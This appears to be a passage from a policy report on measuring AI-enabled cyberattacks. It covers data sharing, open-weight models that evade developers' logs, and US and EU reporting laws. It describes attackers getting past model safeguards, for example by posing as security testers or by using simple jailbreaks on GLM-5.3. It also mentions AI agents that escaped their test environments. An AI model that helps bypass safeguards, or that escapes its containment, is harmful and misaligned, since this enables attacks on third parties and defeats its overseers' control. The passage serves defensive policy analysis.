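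Gold Eagle's funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury made no specific request for it in the 2027 budget. CSIS's proposed research center would partly address this problem by keeping the data outside any one agency, but Congress would have to fund it. CSIS also wants each agency's role set in law, so that a new president could not undo it by executive order.

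Governments also have trouble keeping secrets. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an unauthorized user got into some systems of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, in late November, and that the CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches. Treasury also houses Gold Eagle, whose data on unpatched flaws would be valuable to any attacker. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that concentrating such data in federal systems could attract attackers.

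The risk of being hacked is a reason for governments to collect no more data than they need. A database for statistics can leave out technical details, which would make it a less attractive target than a store of working exploits. The risk doesn't justify keeping all data private, because companies get hacked too.

### Chat logs and the companies that hold them

AI developers have even more reason to withhold customers' conversations from a government than from a private exchange. Customers abroad might leave a provider whose records routinely went to US intelligence.

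A company also has to consider what the government might do to it. In June 2026, the administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security concerns, then relaxed the order weeks later. A developer that reports serious misuse is therefore giving evidence to an authority that can shut down its product. Banks face a similar problem. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

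Intelligence agencies may also want to use what they receive. CSIS acknowledges that the national security community has at times kept unknown flaws for its own intelligence work. The order makes the NSA a consultant on the clearinghouse, so a software maker could reasonably ask whether the agency would keep a flaw submitted for repair for the same purpose.

Monitoring doesn't require bulk access to logs. Police can already demand records of a particular account through the courts, and a review board's subpoenas could be limited to the incident under investigation. To track a trend, a government would need only totals, as a private exchange would. Anthropic's willingness to share threat intelligence early suggests that companies object less to sharing finished analysis than to handing over raw conversations.

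### National limits

GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organizations around the world, and a national CERT would have seen only the victims in its own country. The law also limits what each US agency can see. The NSA works mainly on foreign intelligence, and US law restricts what it may collect inside the United States, where foreign attackers can easily rent servers. The FBI can investigate those servers, but it needs a reason to look at a particular one. Egan and Nie add that the US government can't cooperate with Chinese developers of open-weight models as it does with American companies.

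Spying partly removes the need for AI developers' cooperation, because an agency can watch attackers directly as they use a developer's model. Close allies also share intelligence, as the United States and Britain did over the cryptographic weaknesses. An alliance could agree on one definition of AI involvement and publish a joint figure, which would reveal less about any single agency's access than a national figure would.

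Countries outside such alliances would remain dependent on what the members chose to publish, but they can contribute evidence of their own, as Ukraine's CERT did with LAMEHUG.

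## How much activity open-weight models hide

AI developers' usage logs will remain the best view of how serious attackers use AI as long as those attackers keep using hosted models. If they switch to open-weight models on their own machines, the logs will cover a shrinking and less skilled group of attackers.

The Paris Peace Forum thinks the move to open-weight models is already under way. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that these models have caught up with the best closed ones, so governments can no longer keep strong hacking capabilities from malicious users. Anthropic's September report, however, describes espionage groups and extortion gangs that were still using Claude in 2026. Real cases support both views, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much activity the logs miss.

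### What remains when the model runs elsewhere

AISI points out that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor and ban users, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately.

Use of open-weight models still leaves some traces. A website that distributes models can count downloads, but one download may serve a whole criminal group, and most people who download a model are presumably harmless. The cloud host and the victim also keep records, but neither usually has the prompts.

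Using an open-weight model doesn't always mean running it privately. Some companies host these models for customers and can keep the prompts, just as Anthropic does for Claude. An attacker can also use a closed model through somebody else's account. Each arrangement leaves different records:

| How the attacker reaches the model | Who may have the prompts | Who can cut the attacker off | What else may remain |
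|---|---|---|---|
| Own account with the developer | The developer | The developer | Login and payment details |
| Open-weight model on another company's service | The host | The host | Account, payments, amount of use |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Only the attacker | The cloud provider, by closing the server | Account, payments, traffic volume |
| Open-weight model on the attacker's own machines | Only the attacker | Nobody | Perhaps a download record |
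| Resold or stolen account | The developer, under the wrong name; perhaps the reseller | The developer, until the attacker gets another account | The reseller's customer records |
| Several providers | Each provider, for its own part | Each provider, for its own part | Server names or credentials that connect the parts |

Resellers pool fraudulently created accounts and sell access to them. The Paris Peace Forum calls this a zone of partial visibility. The developer receives the prompts, but many customers' requests may arrive through one account, which makes any one attacker hard to follow. The reseller may have a better record, since it could know which customer sent each request, so police who seized its servers might learn more than the developer could.

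### A hacker in Zhuhai

Unit 42 describes a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who combined several of these arrangements. The hacker gave orders over Telegram to an open-source agent framework called Hermes Agent, which used a DeepSeek model to make decisions.

In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, an automation tool, and found 84 installations. None looked promising, so it compared ten other product families and chose a similar tool, n8n, with 25,209 exposed installations in China. It probed about 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but it couldn't break in because the forms it needed required a login. The hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix software.

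DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this hacker used the company's own hosted service, so DeepSeek received the prompts and could have kept them. The hacker also tested Claude Code and set up OpenAI's Codex, and routed both through a third-party proxy to make the requests harder to trace. Unit 42 learned all this because the agent accidentally put the hacker's entire home directory on a public file server.

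The case shows that activity can be hidden in two ways. An attacker may run a model privately, so that no provider has a record, or use DeepSeek's service, where the provider may have a complete record that Western investigators can't search. An estimate of the hidden share should separate the two because they need different remedies.

### Cost and capability

Wehner expects attackers to leave hosted models under any of three conditions. One is that open-weight models become about as cost-effective.

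The latest measurement of the gap in cyber capabilities comes from Epoch AI. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, were already reporting this result in October, so newer models may have narrowed the gap since. On general ability, the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind on December 3, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

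AISI had measured a cyber gap of four to seven months in July, but it used different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap grew.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability because closed models have improved quickly. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in the British and American test, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.3 came later and is stronger, but its results vary by task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, beating Claude Fable 5. On longer attacks, the security research firm Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that this was still the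 best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Uren's claim is therefore too strong for long, difficult attacks, though it may hold for some narrower tasks.

Attackers also care about price. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
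| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

The open-weight models look cheaper here only because they always succeeded. Suppose a closed model completes a difficult attack in six of ten attempts at $85 each, and an open-weight model completes it in one of ten at $46 each. Each success then costs about $142 with the closed model and $460 with the open-weight one. Wehner notes that attackers could make up some of the difference by running a weaker model for longer or building better software around it.

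AISI's figures are also the prices developers charge to run the models on their own services. An attacker who wants privacy has to rent or buy powerful computers, which may stand idle between attacks. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had not seen hackers use Kimi K3 and thinks it is too expensive for them to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Low prices may therefore draw attackers away from American developers but leave their activity in some other provider's logs.

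Even $460 is trivial to a gang that expects a large ransom, so the gang would probably care more about which model works and who might be watching.

### Safeguards that block too much

Wehner's next condition is that safeguards become too restrictive for attackers to work around. There is good evidence that safeguards affect which models attackers choose. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, told reporters that Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to bypass than DeepSeek's. The attacker Talos saw switch to an uncensored model made a similar choice.

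The difference in safeguards is large. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The research was published for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but usually complied after a few more attempts. Even when a model has been trained to refuse, someone who has its weights can often undo that training.

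A developer still has a record of a request that its model refuses, so a refusal alone doesn't hide the activity. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies and that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, repeated attempts had led its systems to disable an account it believes was linked to the Zhuhai campaign. Developers stop seeing attackers' activity when the attackers give up and go elsewhere.

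This makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. The safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have heard about them and not tried. Either way, loosening safeguards to observe attackers would do more harm than good, since some of the attacks would succeed.

### Work that needs no frontier model

Wehner's last condition, that attackers don't need the best models for most of their work, already holds for many tasks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For roughly $1,000 each, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases that required only one click from the victim.

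TeamT5's cases involve more ordinary work. It obtained scripts and logs showing that groups linked to the Chinese government used DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group used it to write exploit code, and another to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating mundane tasks to AI. The groups may also have grown or received new orders in that time, so AI didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. TeamT5 could not always identify which model a group used.

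In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects private AI agents to affect organized cybercrime broadly. He thinks no single task holds most of that economy back, but agents could help with many tasks at once.

However, an attacker who can manage with a weaker model doesn't necessarily have a reason to leave a hosted one. The freight company's attackers, for example, risked little by asking a hosted model for a polite email. Attackers have the strongest reason to leave when an open-weight model can do the work and a hosted model would refuse it or its provider would report it, which is increasingly the case for exploit writing.

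### Attackers who stayed

Several groups kept using hosted models even though the developers could ban them. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move between machines inside a Taiwanese technology company. The group got past the safeguards by posing as an engineer doing a security test. Another firm, CyCraft, found that during an attack on a Western think tank, a Chinese company selling hacking software asked ChatGPT for help decrypting an employee's Signal messages.

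These cases are especially useful because outside researchers found them. Anthropic's reports would describe some serious attackers even if most had stopped using its models. Outsiders also discovered the attacks on Mexican government bodies, which relied on hosted models. But as with Talos's corpus, much of this evidence comes from people who exposed their own files.

Even groups with the skill to run their own models have reasons to use hosted ones. Hosted models are stronger, and a tool such as Claude Code works without much setup. About 80% of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code. A ban may also do little to stop an attacker who can buy another account. If Anthropic is right to link GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, even an experienced espionage group apparently found the risk of using a hosted model acceptable for some of its work. The group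 may have done other work on private models without Anthropic knowing.

The rising share of riskier accounts in Guru and colleagues' study also suggests that serious attackers had not abandoned Claude. But the development of tools and other capabilities fell by 12% between the two halves of the year, possibly because some people had moved this work to other models. The study ended in March 2026, before the release of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's September report covers cases only up to August. Most of the evidence that attackers stayed therefore predates these models, which gave them the best reason to leave.

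These cases suggest that attackers choose a model for each task instead of abandoning hosted models. American developers probably already miss a substantial part of the activity of Chinese state-linked groups. There is much less evidence about other attackers. Clear cases of fully private use are rare, which could mean either that such use is uncommon or that it is well hidden.

### What three remedies would recover

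Mittelsteadt and colleagues want cloud companies to issue warnings about rented servers. These warnings could identify a suspicious account, but they ordinarily wouldn't reveal its prompts.

Attackers are hard to identify because legitimate customers run the same models on the same kind of server. Suppose 10,000 customers run these models and 20 are attackers. A rule that catches half the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 110 reports, of which 10 would be correct. Evidence that a server was also scanning other companies' networks would raise the share of correct reports. But an attacker can run the model on one server and attack from another, and a state can use its own computers.

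Smaller companies that host open-weight models for customers could contribute prompts and ban accounts, so including them in an exchange would recover much more detail per attack. The exchange would still get nothing from models run on private machines, and it could get only account records from hosts that delete prompts immediately. The Zhuhai case suggests that DeepSeek's records would be among the most useful, though they are also among the least likely to reach a Western exchange.

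**Tests on release.** Evaluators can test an open-weight model to estimate what unseen users could do with it, as UK AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for its own security work, and CAISI's assessment appeared about three weeks after that delay was due to end. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models doesn't cover open-source ones, so US policy may leave a gap in this testing.

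Capability tests don't show how attackers use open-weight models, and they don't set a strict upper limit on what attackers can do with them. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated open-weight models, and attackers can modify a model after its release. But if an attack required a skill far beyond any tested open-weight model, the attacker probably used a closed one, and its developer may have the logs. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six or seven months, so this inference soon stops being reliable for any given skill.

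### A matched sample of attacks

To measure the hidden share, investigators would need a sample of AI-enabled attacks that they found without help from AI developers. They could then ask each provider whether it had records of any of those attacks.

Providers wouldn't have to hand over their logs. An agent working inside a company's network sends the names of that company's machines to the model, so a provider could search for those names. It could search for the text of a phishing email in the same way. Suppose investigators collect 200 attacks and get these results:

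| Result of the search | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A major developer had a record and had already flagged it | 60 |
| A major developer had a record but had missed it | 50 |
| Only a smaller host had a record | 30 |
| Only a cloud provider had a record, without prompts | 20 |
| No participating company had a record | 40 |

45% of the sample would then be missing from the major developers' logs. Adding data from smaller hosts would reduce that to 30%, and cloud reports would provide some information about another 10%. Developers failed to detect 50 attacks that were in their own logs, a separate problem that better detection could fix without anyone else's data.

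If a provider had deleted the prompts before investigators reached a case of hosted use, that case would count as hidden, so the estimate of hidden activity would probably be too high. Investigators would also need to record how much of each attack a provider could see, not just whether it could see any. In the Zhuhai campaign, OpenAI had refused requests while DeepSeek's service handled the autonomous attack, so a yes or no would be misleading.

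The choice of sample matters even more. Investigators would need a random sample of intrusions to avoid overcounting careless attackers, and honeypots and thorough forensics to establish which intrusions involved AI.

A rougher estimate is possible sooner, because investigators who recover an attacker's configuration files, as Unit 42 did, can often see which service each tool connected to. Talos, Gambit Security and Unit 42 could each publish how many attackers used a developer's service, another host, a reseller or a private machine. Comparing cases from before and after GLM-5.3's release would give the first direct evidence of whether attackers are leaving developers' services.

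## Whether data holders will share without a legal duty

To measure how many attacks usage logs miss, AI developers would have to search their records for attacks that outsiders had found and disclose how many they had overlooked. No US law requires this. Every other plan that relies on private data has the same problem.

Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that companies are more candid when they trust the recipient and nobody can sue them over what they share. A security team can then describe a suspicion to its peers on the day it arises. If the law compelled a report, the company's lawyers might trim it to the minimum and wait until the deadline to send it.

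Supporters of a legal duty reply that companies publish what suits them and that most victims stay silent. The way AI developers have disclosed their own accidents supports this view. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of cases this year in which AI agents escaped their test environments. The companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

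A voluntary scheme can work well for defenders and still be a poor source of statistics. Understanding a single attack depends mostly on how candid the report is, but counting attacks requires complete reporting.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The main US law on voluntary sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about threats with each other and with the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act protects companies that follow its rules from liability for sharing, including under antitrust law, and exempts what they share from public disclosure laws. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege. In return, companies must remove personal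 information.

The antitrust protection matters to AI developers because they compete with each other. Without it, their lawyers might worry that regular meetings to share information about banned customers would look like collusion.

The Act protects only certain kinds of information, chiefly "cyber threat indicators". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limits these to information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a software vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, a trick that gets a legitimate user to let an attacker in, or the harm an incident caused. Prompts and chat logs are not listed, so whether they qualify depends on what they contain.

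In the freight company example, the refused request for break-in code would probably qualify, because it describes a way to exploit a flaw. The polite email about an invoice could qualify as a trick on a legitimate user, but only once someone had recognized it as phishing. Sharing the group's full chat history would be harder to justify, because much of it would not be needed to describe the threat.

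It is also unclear whether the list covers jailbreaks. The list includes methods of defeating a security control, which the Act defines as a control that protects an information system or its data. A model's refusal to write malware mostly protects other people's systems, so it may not count as a security control.

The Act also excludes any action that solely violates a consumer service's terms. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, so a ban alone would not make the account's records shareable under the Act. Records of someone who used Claude to write working malware would probably still qualify, since the malware could lead to an attack, but records of someone who only asked questions the policy forbids might not.

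A final category covers "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", if no other law prohibits disclosing it. This could include the fact that a model wrote an exploit. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he recommends updating them in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) to include, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Lawfare (2025) argued for renewing the Act unchanged because Congress had so little time.

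This uncertainty hinders catching attackers more than counting them, because developers face little legal risk in publishing how many accounts they banned. Their main reasons for withholding that number are commercial, and the Act does not address those reasons.

### The lapses, and the sunset on December 11

Congress has inadvertently run a rough test of how much the legal protection matters by letting CISA 2015 lapse twice. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November 12. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that it lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, before Congress extended it to the end of September. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). President Trump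 approved the bill on September 2 as Public Law 119-103.

If companies shared only because of the Act, sharing should have collapsed during its six-week lapse. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in the absence of a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. This is weak evidence because members of his alliance had already committed to sharing, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection. But it suggests that existing members keep sharing out of habit and trust, while legal protection matters more to newcomers. Many of the smaller AI developers and model hosts whose records would be most useful are probably newcomers.

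In late November, the Act was still due to expire on December 11. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defense bill contains a 10-year extension and the Senate version does not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to limit government contacts with social media companies. He objects to past practices at CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, but the Act could lapse again before then.

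Thirty-five business groups wrote to Congress on November 1 in support of the 10-year extension. They argued that defenders need to share information faster because AI has shortened the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) also covers the campaign. The groups' argument is sound for defense, but a company can share quickly under the Act without anyone recording whether the attacker used AI, and none of the listed protections requires recipients to publish a count.

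### How many take part, and how many report

Legal protection doesn't guarantee participation, as the government's sharing program shows. Members of Automated Indicator Sharing connect a server to a federal system to exchange indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. The Congressional Research Service notes that the program mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, although companies can contribute. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

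The Act was in force throughout those years, so a lapse in protection can't explain the fall. Attacks didn't fall by anywhere near 93% either. One large contributor can supply most of the volume in such a program, and its departure then looks like a trend.

Victims' reporting rates are also low, as the Justice Department's estimate of 15% suggests. Most estimates rely on surveys, but the FBI got a more direct measurement when it secretly entered the servers of the ransomware group Hive in 2022. The group's own records showed whom it had attacked, and only about 20% of those victims had reported to law enforcement.

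Both figures concern cybercrime in general, and nobody appears to have measured how often victims report AI-enabled attacks. The rate could be higher if these attacks do more damage, since large breaches are harder to hide. But reports to the police may still not mention AI, because victims often don't know it was used.

### The task force's meeting of November 12

The Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, discussed voluntary reporting on November 12. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, members considered how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences. Emil Michael, a vice chair, gave an update on planned national standards for how AI developers disclose safety incidents and exchange security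 information. The task force didn't adopt a rule or create new legal protections.

Fear of legal consequences discourages operators from sharing data, so removing it would help. Asking specifically for reports of AI-powered attacks is less promising, because operators would have to establish that AI was involved before they knew whether to report. Operators with good forensic teams would report more than those without, and the total might rise only because investigators had improved.

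The government would do better to encourage reports of all serious attacks and ask about signs of AI use in each one. It would then also learn how many attacks showed no such signs, which it needs to know to calculate the share that did.

### What the mandatory rules cover

Several laws already require reports of cyber incidents or AI incidents, or soon will. Legislators wrote none of them to count AI-enabled attacks, and each would capture a different part:

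| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | First deadline | AI-enabled attacks it would capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA), rule pending | Infrastructure operators | Substantial incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment | Potentially many, but not necessarily marked as AI-enabled |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Only catastrophic ones |
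| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Probably the same few |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices | Exploited vulnerability; severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours | Those that exploit a flaw in a product |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Severe ones that a provider can connect to its model |

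The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could become the largest source of victims' reports. The rule proposed under it would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations in 16 sectors (PwC, *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, 2026). Congress passed the law after major attacks showed the limits of voluntary cooperation (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026).

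More than four years later, the duty is still not in force. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finalizing it, and sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The rule was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

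The 2022 law requires victims to describe the attacker's techniques where they can, but it doesn't list AI involvement as a separate item. An analyst would have to read the descriptions to find any mention of AI. If a report didn't mention it, the analyst couldn't tell whether the victim had looked for AI and found none, or had never looked.

California and New York put the duty on AI developers, which have much better evidence of AI involvement. But California's definition of a critical safety incident is very narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The definition also covers stolen model weights or loss of control that injures someone, and models that deceive their developers.

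GTG-1002's campaign would almost certainly fall outside this definition, because people directed it and nobody has reported damage on that scale. Even an attack as costly as the Change Healthcare attack could qualify only if a model had carried it out largely unsupervised. New York's legislators modeled the final version of the RAISE Act on California's law. Its 72-hour deadline would produce reports sooner, but the act wouldn't require reports of the ordinary extortion and espionage cases that make up most of the developers' published casework.

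**The EU Cyber Resilience Act** requires a manufacturer to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report must include any information the manufacturer has about the attacker. That could include the use of AI, but the law doesn't specifically require it. Manufacturers see how their product failed but often know little about who exploited it or with what tools. The law also wouldn't cover the freight company's breach, because the criminals used a clerk's password, not a flaw in the remote-access software.

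The EU AI Act has a lower reporting threshold than California's law. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including those that indirectly lead to serious harm to health or property, or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A separate duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, and has little to do with attackers.

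An AI-enabled attack on a hospital could meet this test, but the provider may never learn of the harm and so never realize it has something to report. A reporting duty on either the provider or the hospital produces an incomplete report until someone combines their records.

### A missing question on CISA's form

CISA introduced a new incident form on November 9, 2026. It covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and uses MITRE ATT&CK terms to describe the attacker's behavior. Neither Mascellino nor CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the notice proposing the form, mentions a question about AI.

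Using ATT&CK only partly makes up for this. Its entry for attackers who obtain AI tools falls under the preparation of an attack, which victims rarely observe. It also has no entry for the scaffolding that made GTG-1002 unusual.

Adding a question to CISA's form would be fairly easy. During the consultation, a member of the public suggested recording how prepared each victim had been, and CISA added a question with four possible answers, from "unprepared" to "well prepared". The agency expected about 26,000 respondents a year, at a total cost to them of $8.9 million, or roughly $340 each. One more multiple-choice question would add little to that cost. CISA would also need to add the question to CIRCIA reports, which will use their own set of questions.

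The wording would matter more than the cost. A yes-or-no question would force victims to guess, and some would have a reason to guess yes, since a breach by an advanced AI agent sounds less embarrassing than one through an unpatched server. The form could instead offer these answers:

- the investigation recovered prompts or found malware that calls a model;
- the attacker's behavior suggested AI, but there was no direct evidence;
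- the investigation looked for AI and found no sign of it;
- nobody looked.

Suppose CISA receives 1,000 reports, of which 600 choose the last answer, that nobody looked for evidence of AI use, and 60 choose the first, that there was direct evidence. Direct evidence then appears in 6% of all reports but in 15% of the 400 cases where somebody looked. Without the last answer, readers would see only the 6% figure, which could double simply because more victims had started looking.

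The question would also need to be asked more than once. Three days after an attack, a victim may still be trying to get the attacker out, and evidence like Gambit Security's can take weeks to surface. Updates would be a natural place to ask again, since CISA already estimates that respondents will spend nearly three times as many hours on them as on first reports.

### CSET's proposals

In a 2024 paper, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a broader system for AI incidents that would combine mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from members of the public. Organizations would have to report certain serious incidents, while voluntary and public reports would pick up cases that the mandatory rules missed.

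Their 2025 follow-up paper sets out what a mandatory report should contain. The main components are the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the AI system, the people and organizations affected, and the context of the incident. If every report had the same components, analysts could compare cases from different industries and agencies.

CSET designed this reporting scheme for harm from AI in general, such as a faulty medical system or a biased hiring tool. In those cases, the organization that reports usually knows which AI system it was using. The scheme fits cyberattacks less well because the attacker is the one using the AI. The victim could describe the harm, the people affected and the context, but would normally have to leave the technical data blank.

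AI developers could supply the technical data, including the model version, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues found missing from the developers' public reports. To cover AI-enabled attacks properly, CSET's system would therefore have to accept two partial reports on one incident and link them. It would also need a component that records how much of the work the AI did, because an attack in which AI only corrected the grammar of a phishing email could be as harmful as one in which it ran the whole intrusion.

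CSET's separation of mandatory and voluntary channels would let victims use the voluntary channel to report AI use that they suspect but can't show, without adding doubtful cases to the mandatory count.

### Over-reporting and legal risk

A legal duty to report, backed by penalties, can produce too many reports as well as too few. A company that can be fined for failing to report, but not for over-reporting, will report anything that might qualify. If one in 20 of the organizations covered by the proposed CIRCIA rule had a reportable incident each year, CISA would receive almost 16,000 reports annually, a heavy load for its reduced staff. Reports that staff had no time to read properly would still be counted in the totals.

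Overlapping laws also create duplicate reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) points out that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Adding up the agencies' figures would count that incident several times. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says officials have given "a lot of attention" to fitting CIRCIA to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A shared ID for each incident would help statisticians identify duplicates even if the deadlines still differed.

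Legal risk affects the quality of reports more than their number. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason not to record that its security was poor or that its staff ignored an alert. An AI developer may hesitate to describe how an attacker got past its safeguards. Congress partly anticipated this in CIRCIA, which exempts reports from public disclosure laws and bars lawsuits based merely on submitting one. These protections are similar to those in the 2015 Act, so a law can require companies to report and also protect them when they do.

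### Confidential reports and public totals

Aviation has long encouraged voluntary reporting of safety problems by protecting the people who report them. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can send confidential accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the accounts. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. People are probably more willing to report to NASA because it isn't the regulator.

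NASA's voluntary reporting program gets the candid reports that supporters of voluntary sharing hope for. But NASA warns users not to infer from its database how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people had the same problem and didn't report it. A voluntary system for AI-enabled attacks would have the same limitation, however much its members trusted it.

Some mandatory reporting laws already keep individual reports confidential while requiring published summaries. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish anonymized findings every quarter. California's emergency services office must produce an anonymized annual summary of critical safety incidents from 2027, but the definition is so narrow that the summary may contain almost nothing. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU agency ENISA must prepare a report on trends every two years. CIRCIA's quarterly findings would be the most useful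 of these for tracking AI-enabled attacks if CISA asked victims about AI.

A comparable duty on AI developers could be much lighter than a duty to report each case. Every quarter, each developer would confidentially tell a body with no enforcement powers how many accounts it had investigated for cyberattacks, how many it had banned and how many staff had worked on detection. Developers would have to report even if the numbers were zero. The body would publish the totals, while sharing case details would remain voluntary and legally protected. Developers would no longer decide whether to release a figure based on how it affected their image, and readers could see whether bans had risen because companies were looking harder.

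Congress could extend the idea to other companies. The Congressional Research Service raises the option of requiring cybersecurity firms, cloud providers or infrastructure operators to share threat information under the 2015 Act. Security firms and cloud providers would be good places to start because a few of them hold records of attacks on thousands of customers, including some who would never report an attack themselves. These companies might object that their customers' incidents are confidential, but requiring them to report only the number of incidents would largely avoid that problem. Such a duty would do little about open-weight models run on private machines, because no law can oblige their users to report.

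## Whether partial counts can show a trend

Even if every AI developer and security company had to publish its totals, those totals would include only the attacks each company caught. From year to year, attackers switch models, detection improves and companies change what they publish. Any of these can change the totals even if the number of attacks stays the same.

The relationship is a simple multiplication:

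published cases = attacks × share the source can see × share detected × share published

For an AI developer, the first share is its coverage, which excludes attacks run on rivals' services or private machines. The second is the proportion of visible attacks that it recognizes, and the third is the proportion of recognized attacks that it publishes. The formula holds only if every published case is real and appears only once.

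In this invented example, attackers move to open-weight models between the two years:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share the developer can see | 80% | 40% |
| Share of those detected | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those published | 25% | 25% |
| Published cases | 100 | 100 |

A developer's published count can stay the same while attacks double. This would happen if the developer saw 800 attacks in each of two years while the number it couldn't see rose from 200 to 1,200, bringing the total from 1,000 to 2,000.

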